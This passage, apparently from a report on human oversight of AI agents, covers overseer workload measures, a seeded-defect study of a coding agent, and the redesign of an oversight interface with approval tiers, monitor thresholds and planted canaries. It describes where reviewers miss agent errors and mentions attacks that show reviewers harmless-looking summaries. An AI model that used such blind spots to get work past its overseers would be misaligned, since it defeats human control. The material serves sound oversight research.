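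Ratings and performance can also disagree because they respond to different features of the work. According to Yeh and Wickens (1984), in *Why Do Performance and Subjective Workload Measures Dissociate?*, ratings depend more on how many tasks a person is doing, and are less sensitive than performance to competition between tasks for the same resources. Derrick and Wickens (1984), in *A Multiple Processing Resource Explanation of the Subjective Dimensions of Operator Workload*, had people do two tasks at once, either identical or different. People performed better when the tasks were different and used separate resources, but rated both combinations as equally difficult. Their heart measurements showed signs of higher workload when the tasks were different, even though they performed better.

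These results are a problem for anyone who chooses dashboards by workload questionnaire. An overseer who has to follow a trace while reading a diff is doing two tasks whether the trace is printed or spoken, so the ratings may be the same even if one format causes more missed errors. Ratings may also penalise a useful display because it gives people more to do. In the side chat study described earlier, for example, the median rating of mental demand doubled, but that alone doesn't show that people were worse at noticing the agent's mistakes.

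### Probing for spare attention

An experimenter can measure how much attention people have left by giving them a small extra task and scoring their performance, rather than by asking them. *Detection-Response Task* (Stojmenova and Sodnik, 2018) describes the standard version from driving research. Every three to five seconds, the driver sees a light, hears a tone or feels a vibration, and presses a button strapped to a finger. A press counts if it comes between 100 and 2,500 milliseconds after the signal. Slower presses and more missed signals suggest that the driver's other tasks are using more attention.

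The signal has to use a sense that the work leaves free. An overseer who misses a light at the edge of the screen may have been looking at the other side, but a vibration on the collarbone avoids this problem. *Age-Related Differences in the Cognitive, Visual, and Temporal Demands* describes a study that measured mental load by response times to a vibration and visual demand by missed lights. The method comes from driving, but *Design and validation of a simulated multitasking environment* applied it to a simulation of an infantry squad leader's job, with a vibrating chip on the forearm.

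The same arrangement could work for someone reviewing code, but it would disturb them. At one signal every four seconds, a ten-minute review would require 150 button presses. In an experiment, Stojmenova and Sodnik found that the signals made drivers' acceleration less steady and affected their performance on another mental task, even though their pupils showed no sign of extra load. Biondi (2024), in *Adopting Stimulus Detection Tasks for Cognitive Workload Assessment*, considers the interference minimal, especially in real driving. The signals may interfere more with reading code, because a reader may lose their place when pressing the button, whereas a driver can stay in lane.

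Biondi's main concern is that people may respond slowly either because they are overloaded or because they have too little to do and have become drowsy. His team found slower responses when drivers used partly automated cars, and concluded that the drivers were under-stimulated. Other researchers found the same pattern and concluded that supervising the automation had increased drivers' workload. The response times alone couldn't show which conclusion was right.

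An overseer of AI agents can be overloaded at one point and bored at another within the same hour, so a probe needs a second measure. Biondi recommends adding ratings or physiological recordings. Changing the conditions of the experiment can also help tell the two states apart. The overseer was probably overloaded if responses to the probe speed up when the agent works more slowly, and probably bored if they speed up when the overseer gets more to do.

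### Eyes and heart

An eye tracker records where people look, how long each look lasts and how far the eyes jump between looks. It can show that someone never looked at the diff, but it can't easily distinguish reading from staring. The recording gives people no extra task, though the glasses and calibration remind them that somebody is watching.

Pupil size can measure mental effort because pupils widen slightly when people think hard. Pupils also respond to brightness, so switching from a dark terminal to a white web page can change their size even when effort stays the same. Blinking also has limits as a measure of workload, since *Blink counts can differentiate between task type and load* (2017) found no significant correlation between the two in a communications task that made few visual demands.

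Researchers who use the heart to gauge workload usually measure how much the time between beats varies, and less variation is commonly taken as a sign of higher workload. But Matthews and colleagues describe some studies in which a harder task increased the variation and others in which it decreased it. They also cite an experiment with five kinds of physiological sensor whose readings were largely unrelated to one another and to people's ratings of workload. If the sensors were all measuring the same workload, their readings should have risen and fallen together.

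A manager therefore has no dependable way to base a decision on a heart reading. A watch can collect data all day without interrupting the overseer, but the reading may change because the overseer is anxious, has just climbed the stairs or is getting used to the room.

### The fate of 71 silent defects

With seeded defects, the experimenter can observe whether someone notices an error instead of inferring it from their state. Dissanayake and colleagues combined this method with most of the others in a laboratory study published in October 2026. Their 36 participants worked with a coding agent that sometimes produced faulty code. Six described themselves as beginners in Python, 23 as intermediate and seven as advanced.

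Each person completed six short programming tasks in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent's code was correct in one task, visibly broken in another, and silently defective in the third. The broken code failed the automatic checks required before submission, and a comment explained the problem. The silently defective code passed those checks, which covered only basic functionality, as the researchers had warned everyone. People could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples, and question the agent. After the first round, they saw how their three solutions had done.

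One recording had no usable result, which left 71 silent defects. People resolved 28 of them, or 39%. The researchers traced what happened in each case:

| What the person did | Cases |
|---|---|
| Relied on the required checks alone | 6 |
| Checked in a general way, such as by rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested for a plausible problem, but not the one in the code | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect without recognising it | 5 |
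| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
| Resolved it | 28 |

The table separates failures that a count of unresolved defects would combine. Four people had noticed the error, so inattention can't explain those cases. Five had the evidence on their screens and misread it. The largest group ran code and sent messages but never did anything that would have exposed the defect. A supervisor watching them might have thought they were overseeing the agent well.

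Confidence ratings did not help identify the failures. For 34 of the 43 unresolved defects (79%), people rated their confidence that the solution met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their average confidence was only slightly higher when they had resolved the defect. Ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative. The 16 people who resolved one silent defect but not the other rated themselves almost a point more thorough on the one they resolved. These thoroughness ratings were useful only for comparing the same person's work on different defects, not for comparing people.

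Time on task differed most clearly between outcomes. People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others. But some of the extra time must have gone into repairing the code and testing the repair, which only people who found the defect had to do, so the difference doesn't show that five more minutes of reading would have revealed the error or give managers a minimum review time. The billing task had the highest success rate even though it took the least time, an average of 6.1 minutes.

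In one task, the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them, and nine of 12 people fixed it. Only one of 12 fixed the hardest defect, where the code used "less than or equal to" instead of "less than" and so merged classes scheduled back to back. People were nearly as confident about this defect as about the refund error. A study that planted only billing errors would have made human oversight look quite good.

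The overall difference in eye movements between successes and failures was misleading. Across all the cases, people made fewer separate looks per minute when they resolved a defect (147) than when they didn't (167). But the 16 people with one success and one failure made about seven more looks per minute during the success. The overall difference apparently came from which people resolved defects, rather than from a change in how they looked when they did. The analysis also measured eye movements only in general. Measuring whether people looked at the defective line and then back at the requirement might have worked better.

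None of the heart and breathing measures from a smartwatch reliably distinguished successes from failures, or defective tasks from correct ones. They mainly showed people becoming calmer as the session went on. Pausing was a better sign of success than activity. When people resolved a defect, they had spent 62% of the time not typing, compared with 43% when they failed to resolve it. This is consistent with reading or thinking, but someone who wasn't paying attention would produce the same record.

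The participants also filled in the NASA-TLX after every task, but the article doesn't report the results, so it can't show whether people who missed defects felt a higher workload, a lower one or neither.

### After a visible failure

Several people whom Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed before their experiment said that an obvious mistake by an AI made them pay attention again. In the experiment, people resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after visibly broken code, and 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The researchers suggest that people check more carefully after a visible failure, and that one success may be enough to make them less careful again.

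The sample is too small to support a strong conclusion. The 11 cases came from only six people, and if the cases were independent, the true success rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 41%. With one more success in that group, the difference would not have been statistically significant under a standard test. The tasks also differed between the groups, although the result held after adjusting for task difficulty.

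The article gives an overall success rate of 40% (14 of 35) after a visible failure, but the successes in the two groups add up to only 13. Its task-level significance test matches 13 of 24 for the first group, so the reported count for that group may be one too low.

The explanation has a more serious problem. People who hadn't yet seen broken code in that round resolved 39% of silent defects. If a visible failure makes people alert and the alertness then wears off, they should return to about 39%, not drop to 9%. Either seeing a failure fixed made them less careful than before, or the 9% figure is low partly by chance. With six people, the second seems more likely.

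Success improved from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, after people had seen their results. They were no more likely to do extra checks, but their checks were better targeted. One participant said that a failed task "made me think there might be a trap". Seeded defects disturb the work mainly because people who know that someone is planting errors look for them. Four of the six tasks in this study began with faulty code, so overseers who see one bad diff in 100 would probably do worse.

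### An experiment on a dashboard's attention cost

The study didn't compare interfaces, so it can't show whether a trace would have made people miss more defects. Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, in *Challenges of Human Oversight*, a report on a 2025 research seminar, recommend comparative studies of interface designs, and include both the detection of wrong outputs and the overseer's cognitive load among the things to measure. A dual-task experiment could do this with three conditions:

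- **Output only.** People review diffs, some of which contain seeded defects. The trace panel is blank.
- **Dashboard only.** People follow the trace and report seeded events in it, such as the agent opening a file it was told to leave alone. The diff panel is blank.
- **Both.** People do the two jobs together, with both kinds of error present.

Time limits and panel positions stay the same throughout. Each defect appears in different conditions for different participants, because defects as unequal as those in the coding-agent study could otherwise by themselves create a difference in results between screens. The experimenter includes correct diffs and uneventful traces to count false alarms. Participants see their results only at the end, so they don't learn about the traps halfway through.

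The defects in the code shouldn't be detectable from the trace. Otherwise the trace would both distract people and help them find the defects, and the result would mix the two effects. A separate set of defects that contradict the agent's stated plan could measure how much the trace helps.

For each task, the cost is the share of single-task performance that people lose:

dual-task cost = (P(alone) − P(both)) ÷ P(alone) × 100%

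P is the proportion of seeded errors detected. If people catch 60% of code defects when they only read diffs, and 48% when they also follow the trace, the relative drop is 12 ÷ 60, or 20%. The simpler form used earlier, which Wickens also describes, subtracts one score from the other and gives 12 percentage points. Both are worth reporting, because a fall from 10% to 8% is also a 20% drop but adds only 2 missed defects per 100, compared with 12 in the first example.

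The experimenter has to control which task people put first by telling them and paying them accordingly, for instance four times as much for finding a code defect as for noticing an event in the trace. The invented figures below show what could happen if the same people used the same screen under two sets of instructions.

| Instruction | Code defects caught, alone and with both | Cost | Trace events caught, alone and with both | Cost |
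|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put the code first | 60%, 57% | 5% | 80%, 48% | 40% |
| Treat both equally | 60%, 48% | 20% | 80%, 64% | 20% |

The trace may be nearly harmless for overseers who can ignore it, but it wouldn't be for those whose employer expects them to watch it as well. An experimenter who tested only the first instruction and scored only the code would miss this difference and conclude that the trace was nearly harmless.

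Participants can give ratings after each block without interfering with detection. The button-press probe should have its own blocks, because it adds a third task and might cause misses that researchers would wrongly attribute to the dashboard.

### How many defects the experiment needs

An experiment with too few defects can easily miss a real cost. Researchers usually aim for 80% power, meaning that if the effect is real, four out of five experiments of that size would detect it. For two proportions, p₁ and p₂, and the usual 5% threshold for significance, the number of independent observations per condition is about

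n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

With detection rates of 60% and 48%, this gives 7.84 × 0.4896 ÷ 0.0144, or about 270 observations per condition. Comparing the output-only condition with the combined one therefore takes about 540 observations of people facing a defect. A larger drop is easier to find, and if detection fell to 40%, about 95 observations per condition would be enough.

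Few experiments on AI agents come close. The table shows how likely each of four studies described so far would have been to detect a fall from 60% to 48% if every observation had been independent. Two of the studies didn't compare interfaces, so their chances are calculated as if half of their observations had come from each of two screens.

| Experiment | People | Errors to catch per condition | Chance of detecting the fall |
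|---|---|---|---|
| Finished web tasks with two interfaces | 12 | 24 | 13% |
| Coding agent with silent defects, if split | 36 | about 35 | 17% |
| Manipulative websites, alone or supervising | 22 | 176 | 62% |
| Dangerous commands in approval prompts, if split | 1,053 | about 526 | 98% |

With about 35 defects per condition, detection would have to fall from 60% to about 28% for a test to have 80% power. A team that ran such a test and found no significant difference would learn very little about whether its dashboard was safe.

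Repeated judgments from one person aren't fully independent, because careful reviewers tend to catch more defects than careless ones. Suppose separate groups use the two screens, each person sees ten defects, and results from the same person have a correlation of 0.1. The number of defects required then grows by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.1, to about 513 per group, or 52 people per group. Having the same people use both screens cancels out differences in general skill and usually requires fewer people, but it doesn't cancel out differences in how easily the trace distracts each person.

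Even the test of planted commands would be too small to detect a 20% relative drop in how often people reject dangerous commands. Its testers rejected only 13.6% of them, so researchers would need nearly 2,300 people per interface to detect a fall to about 10.9%.

The experiment also takes longer if defects are as rare as they are in real work. If one diff in ten is defective, 270 defects require 2,700 diffs per condition, or 225 hours of reviewing at five minutes each. Experimenters could save time by planting defects more densely, but reviewers would then expect them, and the measured detection rates would be too high. The estimate of how much the dashboard harms detection might also be wrong, since people who expect an error in every other diff may find it easier to ignore the trace.

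## Designing and arranging the oversight interface

Suppose a billing team has one developer supervising five coding agents. The diff fills the left half of a wide monitor, and a live trace scrolls down the right half. Below them, eight gauges show measures such as the agent's confidence and how full its context window is. Every shell command brings up an approval prompt, and an automated monitor chimes whenever it flags an action. Tang and colleagues note that similar split screens are common.

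The redesign below changes one thing at a time. Some changes rest on repeated experiments with pilots and drivers, while others are only proposals, so the team would have to test the redesign by planting defects and comparing how many of them people catch at the old and new stations. The team starts by reducing the work, because drone pilots found more targets when an autopilot took over a task than when they heard information instead of seeing it.

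### Deciding which actions need a person

The billing team first removes most of the approval prompts, because people who see a long run of safe prompts get used to approving them. It then sorts the agents' actions by the harm a mistake could cause. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends explicitly choosing a kind of oversight for each type of risky action, including payments, deletions, credentials, permission changes and outside messages, while low-risk browsing may need only a log and a later check. The team's agents can now read files and run tests freely, but their edits wait for review, each real refund needs approval, and they have no access to the live customer database.

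OpenAI's Operator has similar tiers, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). Users confirm actions with real-world consequences and have to watch the agent on sensitive sites such as email. The agent declines some high-risk tasks.

A rule may let through a harmful action that looks safe, such as an edit to a settings file that a payment program reads overnight. The team can test its rules on a month of old logs and count the harmful actions that would have run without anyone seeing them.

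The developer then approves a plan with two or three milestones instead of 40 separate commands. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) cites earlier work in which users preferred to confirm intermediate steps rather than confirm only at the end, because one early mistake can spread and force a restart.

*Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence. It compared four oversight strategies with 48 people on live websites. Agents took fewer problematic actions under the strategies that used plans, but those strategies did not help people as much in correcting such actions once they were visible. Plan approval therefore prevents some errors, but people still need to review the output.

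### What the reviewer sees first

When an agent finishes, the new station first shows the requirements the code had to meet and the assumptions the agent made. For the refund function, these might include "refunds reduce the customer's total" and "refunds apply before tax". The developer can often judge an assumption like the second one without reading any code, and reading it here takes much less effort than finding it in a trace.

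The evidence for this layout is mixed. When Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested something similar, people caught no more wrong answers and felt more confident about the ones they missed, possibly because of the green ticks. The new station has no ticks. Beside the refund requirement, it shows a sample invoice with $100 of charges and a $20 refund, along with the total that the code returns. The refund bug makes that total $120, which the developer can see is wrong. Someone other than the agent should choose the sample invoices, because an agent that overlooked refunds might pick only invoices without any.

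Putting the invoice next to the function also spares the developer from remembering one while looking at the other. Experiments with bars and shapes support showing information together when people have to combine it, although the augmented-reality test found no reliable effect of distance. The drawback is that people may examine the lines linked to the evidence and neglect the rest.

Dissanayake and colleagues conclude that people need help recognising when the evidence in front of them can't support their conclusion. The station therefore also lists what nobody has checked, such as a refund larger than the original charge.

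An automated monitor might help write that list. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) introduces AgentMonBench, a test of whether monitors can find important choices that an agent never reported to its user and can point to the evidence for them. Such choices include assumptions the agent made when its instructions were incomplete, and departures from those instructions. But a developer who relies on the list has less reason to look for anything missing from it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* warns of attacks that present reviewers with harmless-looking summaries. Each entry should therefore link to the original record, and the team should sometimes remove a true entry to see whether anyone notices.

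### Hiding the trace and pausing the agent

The interface hides the live trace and most of the gauges behind a button, because scrolling text draws the developer's eyes away from a still diff and nobody can read both at once. The evidence for this is fairly strong, but most of it comes from studies in cockpits and simulators. A gauge stays visible only if its reading would change what the developer does next, so the cost gauge appears only when an agent nears its budget.

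Some errors show only in the trace, as when the agent in the fruit-fly experiment used one fly to stand for all of them. The developer therefore opens the trace when something looks doubtful and for a random sample of finished runs. *From Task to Intentionality Automation* (Simões-Marques, 2026) proposes organising an agent's record into four levels, from the purpose of the work through its planning and tools down to the data and code. A developer who wondered why an agent had changed the tax module could start with the goal and follow one branch down. The proposal has not been tested in an experiment.

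The agent also pauses while the developer reviews its work. If it kept writing 20 lines a minute, it would add 100 lines during a five-minute review, and some of them might depend on the bug. Laboratory experiments suggest that a fast pace makes it harder to do two things at once, but they don't show how much a pause would help with code.

Pausing wastes some of the agent's time, and it can be dangerous when the agent is halfway through moving records between databases. Langer and colleagues describe the same problem with self-driving cars, where designers have to ask whether the vehicle has a "safe state" and can always reach it. The billing team therefore has to mark safe stopping points in advance.

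### Using sound only to call attention

The new station chimes only when an agent can't continue without a person or proposes to do something irreversible, whereas the old station's chime could mean almost anything. When an agent finishes its work, a card appears silently. Drone pilots noticed failures much sooner when they heard an alarm, but a sound can also pull someone away from what they are reading. If a chime can wait, the station delays it until the developer has finished the current diff.

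Each chime comes with a card that gives the reason for the request and the possible responses, as Langer and colleagues recommend for remote supervisors of self-driving cars. It might read, "Two tax tables disagree. Use the newer one, use the older one, or open both." The card saves the developer from reconstructing the problem, but the correct response may not be among the choices. The team should test the chime by measuring how quickly people respond to it and how many seeded defects they miss in the diff they were reviewing when it sounded.

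### Setting the alert threshold

The team can set the monitor's threshold by working out how much review time it takes to find each additional harmful action. In the earlier example, 10 of the 1,000 actions are harmful. Suppose each alert takes two minutes to check.

If the monitor wrongly flags 1% of harmless actions, checking its alerts takes about 34 minutes and finds 7.3 harmful actions on average. At 5%, checking takes almost two hours and finds 9.0, which is about 48 extra minutes for each additional harmful action found. Going from 5% to 20% would take about six extra hours for each additional one. If a missed action takes an average of three hours to repair, it is worth raising the rate to 5% but not to 20%.

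This calculation assumes that people check the last alert as carefully as the first. But false alarms make them slower and more sceptical, so a sensitive monitor will probably find fewer harmful actions than calculated. A higher threshold makes each alert more believable, but the monitor then misses more harmful actions, so people have less reason to assume an action is safe when there is no alert. The team should set separate thresholds for leaking customer data and misnaming a file, and recalculate them when the rate of harmful actions changes.

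### How many agents and how many people

With five-minute reviews, the earlier fan-out calculation suggests that one person can comfortably supervise two agents. The billing team therefore cuts the number from five to two, which reduces waiting and leaves the developer fewer half-finished reviews to remember. It also lowers output and increases idle time. A developer interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* complained that following an agent too closely made them "more of a maintainer of AI" than someone who benefits from it. The team could try two, three and five agents and count both the seeded defects caught and the work completed.

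Another option is to have one person review the output while another follows the diagnostics, so that neither has to read two streams of text at once. The table below compares this with having two people each do both jobs, using the invented detection rates from the dashboard experiment.

| Arrangement | Code defects caught | Trace events caught |
|---|---|---|
| One person does both jobs | 48% | 64% |
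| Two people do one job each | 60% | 80% |
| Two people each do both jobs | 73% | 87% |

The last row has the best result because it assumes that the two people's misses are independent. Dividing the jobs catches more code defects if the second person would find less than about 23% of those the first one missed. That could easily happen with hard defects that nearly everyone misses, or if each person relaxes because the other is checking too. In Skitka's experiment, a second person who shared the monitoring didn't reduce omission errors.

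Dividing the jobs between people also makes it harder to notice when the code contradicts the plan, so the reviewer still needs the requirements even if a colleague watches the security alerts and the agent's actions. A fair test would give each arrangement the same number of working hours.

### Making people judge first

Some measures change what the overseer has to do before approving something. One of them, cognitive forcing, makes people stop and think before they accept a machine's answer, for example by requiring them to give their own answer first.

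In a study of 199 people, *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three "forcing" versions of an AI interface. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. One forcing version made people answer before they saw the AI's suggestion, another made them wait 30 seconds for it, and the third made them click to ask for it. Other participants saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately, or had no AI.

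| | Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | Right ingredient overall |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 49% | 42% |
| Suggestion shown at once | 8% | 56% |
| Cognitive forcing | 27% | 57% |

With forcing, people followed the AI's wrong choice of ingredient 48% of the time, compared with 64% without it. They still did much worse when the AI was wrong than people who had no AI. Overall accuracy hardly changed, and the published averages imply that people did slightly worse with forcing when the AI was right (about 67%, compared with 72%). Forcing would therefore be most useful where accepting a bad suggestion does much more harm than rejecting a good one.

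The three versions didn't differ reliably from one another, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first works better than a short wait. People rated the forcing versions as more complex. Those who enjoy demanding mental work benefited more than those who don't on the score for the whole answer, including the replacement, but both groups got better at finding the right ingredient.

In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review an AI-written plan and a draft for each of five writing tasks, three of which contained a planted error. One group answered questions about the assumptions behind the plan's steps, another considered what would happen if an important step changed, a third did both, and a control group did neither.

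People who examined assumptions accepted fewer faulty drafts than people who answered "what if" questions. The paper's abstract says examining assumptions "most effectively reduced overreliance", but the difference from the control group wasn't statistically reliable. The paper also reports an adjusted analysis in which people who examined assumptions had lower odds of judging correctly than the control group, although their unadjusted accuracy was the highest of any group.

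The adjusted analysis also shows people doing better on drafts with errors, whereas the unadjusted results show the reverse. Both contradictions would arise if the model had mistakenly been set up to predict wrong judgments instead of right ones. In that case, the adjusted result favours examining assumptions; otherwise, it counts against doing so. Until someone reanalyses the data, the experiment is a poor basis for adding such questions to every plan.

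The billing team could use forcing more narrowly. Before the station shows the total that the code returns for the sample invoice, the developer types the total they expect. A developer who has typed $80 is unlikely to accept $120. The question has a definite answer and takes a few seconds, but people will tire of it if it appears for every diff, so the team would ask it only for code that moves money. The check would fail if the developer copied the expected total from the agent's plan.

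### Seeded defects as a routine check

A team can also plant defects in ordinary work to see whether reviewers still catch them. Mitchell and colleagues call these "canaries" and suggest that a reviewer who misses one could take a break, switch tasks or be retrained. They did not test this on people who oversee agents.

Canaries, or planted defects, are better for checking a station or a team than for judging an individual, because one missed defect is weak evidence about a reviewer. Someone who normally catches 60% of defects will miss any given canary 40% of the time, and three in a row about 6% of the time. If a developer reviews 100 diffs a week and one in 20 contains a canary, the team would need about eight weeks of results both before and after a change to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in that developer's catch rate from 60% to 30%. Ten developers together would provide enough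 results in less than a week for each period.

Planted defects also make bad diffs more common. If one diff in 100 has a real defect, planting a defect in one of every 20 makes bad diffs about six times as common. Reviewers may become more willing to object, which could help them catch real errors but also lead them to reject more good code, so the team has to count false alarms. The planted defects should vary as much as real ones do, or reviewers will learn to recognise them. The station must also remove every planted defect before the code can run, even if a reviewer approves it.

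Mitchell and colleagues warn that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers may turn the results into performance scores, which would give reviewers a reason to concentrate on finding canaries. The billing team tells its developers that planted defects exist and reports results only for the team as a whole.

### Rest and rotation

Mackworth's clock experiments gave better evidence for breaks than for reminders to concentrate. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest working in shifts on long-running tasks, and rotating between AI-assisted and unassisted versions of the same work. The billing developer, for example, could review agents' code in the morning and write code alone in the afternoon. That might relieve the monotony and keep their programming skills in practice.

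Anyone who takes over a code review halfway through a diff has to work out what the last reviewer had checked, so the team switches reviewers only at milestones. The right length for a review session is unknown. To estimate it, the team can vary the timing of breaks at random and compare how many planted defects reviewers catch before and after each break.

### Reminders to pay attention

An eye tracker could warn developers when they approve a diff without looking at it. Cars already give drivers similar warnings. *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024), from the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, describes how 14 drivers adapted to these warnings. They each drove a Tesla for a month and had never used a system like its Autopilot before. If the steering wheel didn't detect their hands, they got a reminder on the display, followed by louder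 and more insistent alarms. As a last resort, the car slowed to a stop and locked them out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

The drivers triggered 3,858 warnings in a little over 12,000 miles with Autopilot on, or about one every three miles. Between the first week and the fourth, the rate of initial reminders rose by 26% while the rate of escalations fell by 64%, as drivers had learned to nudge the wheel before a reminder escalated. They also spent more of the period around each reminder looking away from the road, with their hands off the wheel, or doing something else.

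The escalating alarms clearly changed what drivers did, but much of what they learned was how to keep the sensor from setting off the alarm. About half of the warnings came when drivers already had a hand on the wheel, so they had good reason to treat warnings as a nuisance. The study had no comparison group without reminders, so some of the change may reflect growing comfort with the car. IIHS says the effect on safety is hard to measure.

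Watching a driver's eyes is closer to measuring attention, but it can fail too. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB, 2026) lists the limitations of driver monitoring among the safety issues in two fatal crashes involving Ford's hands-free BlueCruise system. In the moments before each crash, neither the driver nor the car braked or steered. According to CNN (2026), the board found that the monitoring missed glances away from the road. According to Jalopnik's *NTSB Recommends Ford BlueCruise Changes After Fatal Crash Investigation*, such systems can't distinguish a driver watching the road from one looking at a phone held up in front of their face.

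An eye tracker at the review station would have trouble detecting inattention, because a developer can look straight at the plus sign without thinking about it. The billing team settles for a simpler reminder. When the developer clicks "approve", the station lists any changed lines that have never appeared on the screen. Developers can defeat this by scrolling quickly, so the team judges the reminder by how many seeded defects developers catch, not by how many reminders they avoid.

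### Eight tutors and a learning assistant

Few studies follow overseers through months of ordinary work. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) studied eight university tutors for three months as they reviewed an AI assistant's conversations with 159 statistics students. Each tutor had to give feedback on at least five conversations a week. At a workshop after six weeks, the tutors described the task as repetitive and said they couldn't tell whether their feedback had any effect.

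In the ninth week, the researchers changed the interface so that tutors could filter conversations, save them for later, share them with other tutors and send messages to students. Tutors also began to receive comments on their own feedback. The researchers rewrote the assistant's instructions once, using the tutors' earlier feedback, so that the tutors could see it make a difference.

The filter and the sharing page were the most popular changes. Seven tutors valued being able to choose which conversations to review, and having that choice made the work less monotonous. But the most interesting conversations aren't necessarily the ones with the most serious errors, so a team that adopts such a filter for oversight should also assign some conversations at random.

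Tutors said that sharing conversations gave them a sense of community, and some had already been doing it through private channels. But all but one rated the task as sociable as before or less so. Faas and colleagues suspect that the new feature made tutors notice how little contact the work involved. Ratings of mastery, which covered how well tutors understood the task and their effect on it, rose for seven tutors and stayed the same for the eighth.

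The changes did not resolve the tutors' doubts about whether their work mattered, and all eight raised the question again at the final workshop. The researchers had updated the assistant only once, so a better display could have shown the tutors little more. Developers would be in a similar position if they reported the same fault in an agent every week and nobody fixed it.

The tutors also had no agreed standard for good answers. One noticed that they had criticised the assistant for something in one conversation and for the opposite in another. An interface can show reviewers where they disagree and help them discuss it, but someone with authority has to decide what the assistant should do. In the billing team, for example, that person would decide whether a refund should apply before or after tax.

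The study can't show whether the changes improved oversight, because it didn't measure how many of the assistant's errors the tutors caught. The tutors also had only about three weeks with the new interface, near the end of a semester when their other work was increasing.

### Whether a better interface is enough

Mitchell and colleagues argue that current agents gradually make people worse at overseeing them. People who hand over their work get less practice at it and lose some of the skill they need to judge it. They also have to approve more and more material, much of it in confident summaries that are easy to accept. If AI developers then train agents on those approvals, they reward whatever tired people let through, and the next agent's output becomes even easier to approve.

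The last step is a prediction, and the evidence for lost skills comes largely from settings other than agent oversight. It includes workers' own reports and early research that found weaker brain connectivity in people who used a language model to write essays. This evidence doesn't show that a developer who supervises agents for a year will become worse at finding bugs.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that people's adaptation to search engines is a poor guide to whether they will adapt to agents, because an agent takes actions that someone has to authorise as the work proceeds, whereas a search engine returns results for someone to evaluate. The Tesla drivers' behaviour suggests that people who do adapt may adapt to the safeguard instead of to the risk.

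Mitchell and colleagues argue that better explanations and logs can help, but that no interface can fully make up for a reviewer's exhaustion or lack of expertise. They want employers to choose qualified reviewers, keep them separate from people who benefit when the work passes, and drop output targets that discourage careful checking. Passi and Singh argue that companies treat users as a safety mechanism without giving them the authority or resources to do the job, so users risk becoming "liability sponges" who take the blame.

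A more radical approach is to give people less to oversee. Anthropic's classifier blocked far more of the dangerous commands than its human testers rejected, so perhaps people shouldn't do that job at all. The refund bug doesn't need a human reviewer either, because an automated rule that a customer's total can never exceed the charges would reject the wrong sign every time. Restricting an agent's access can be even more reliable. For example, an agent can't delete the customer database if it has no access to it.

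Mitchell and colleagues also recommend automated checks and limits on autonomy, so the disagreement is mainly about how much human oversight these can replace. A rule covers only what somebody thought to specify, so the rule about totals would miss a refund credited to the wrong customer. Automating the easy cases also leaves people with the hardest ones and less practice at handling them, a problem Lisanne Bainbridge called an "irony of automation" in 1983.

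Automation makes most sense where the team can state exactly what must never happen, and restricting the agent's access makes most sense where a mistake would be irreversible and the agent can do useful work without that access. The remaining decisions, about what the team wants and whether the code does it, need a reviewer with enough time to read, the expertise to recognise a mistake and the authority to reject the work.

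### Design choices and how to test them

The evidence column shows how well research supports each choice for overseeing AI agents. In every test, the team should count false alarms as well as missed errors.

| Design choice | Reason | Evidence | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict actions, or require approval, according to their consequences | Fewer safe prompts to approve by habit | Strong that people miss rare dangers; little on particular rules | Apply the rules to old logs and count harmful actions that nobody would have seen |
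| Approve plans with milestones | Catches misunderstandings early | One comparison with 48 people; fewer problematic actions, but less benefit for correcting them | Plant errors in both plans and finished code |
| Show requirements and assumptions first | Less effort to check what matters | Mixed; faster in one small test, but no more errors caught | Remove a true assumption and see who notices |
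| Put evidence beside the output | People can compare the two without relying on memory | Moderate in laboratory tasks, with one null result on distance | Compare sample results with green ticks |
| Hide live diagnostics | Movement and text draw attention from the diff | Fairly strong in cockpits and simulators; indirect for code | Plant some errors in the code and others only in the trace |
| Pause the agent during review | Prevents new work from outrunning the reviewer | Indirect, from experiments on pace | Compare errors caught and total time, with and without pauses |
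| Reserve sound for urgent requests | Reaches people who are looking elsewhere | Good for noticing alarms; little for code review | Measure response time and defects missed in the interrupted diff |
| Set alert thresholds by review time | Avoids false alarms that cost more than they save | Sound arithmetic, but people's responses vary | Try two thresholds and sample unflagged actions |
| Limit agents per person | Less waiting and fewer interrupted reviews | Moderate from queueing calculations and drone simulations | Count defects caught with two, three and five agents |
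| Divide output and diagnostics between two people | Neither has to read two streams at once | Weak; a second person doesn't always help | Compare with two full reviewers for the same working hours |
| Predict a result before seeing it | Makes people form their own view | Moderate for simple decisions; unclear for AI plans | Plant errors with and without the question |
| Plant defects routinely | Shows whether people still catch errors | Good as a measurement; untested as a way to improve oversight | Check whether detection of other errors also improves |
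| Schedule breaks and rotation | Counters fatigue and monotony | Good for breaks in the laboratory; little on rotation | Randomise break times and compare detection before and after |
| Remind people about unseen code | Catches approvals of code that nobody opened | Weak; drivers learned to satisfy a similar check | Compare defects caught in the first and fourth weeks |
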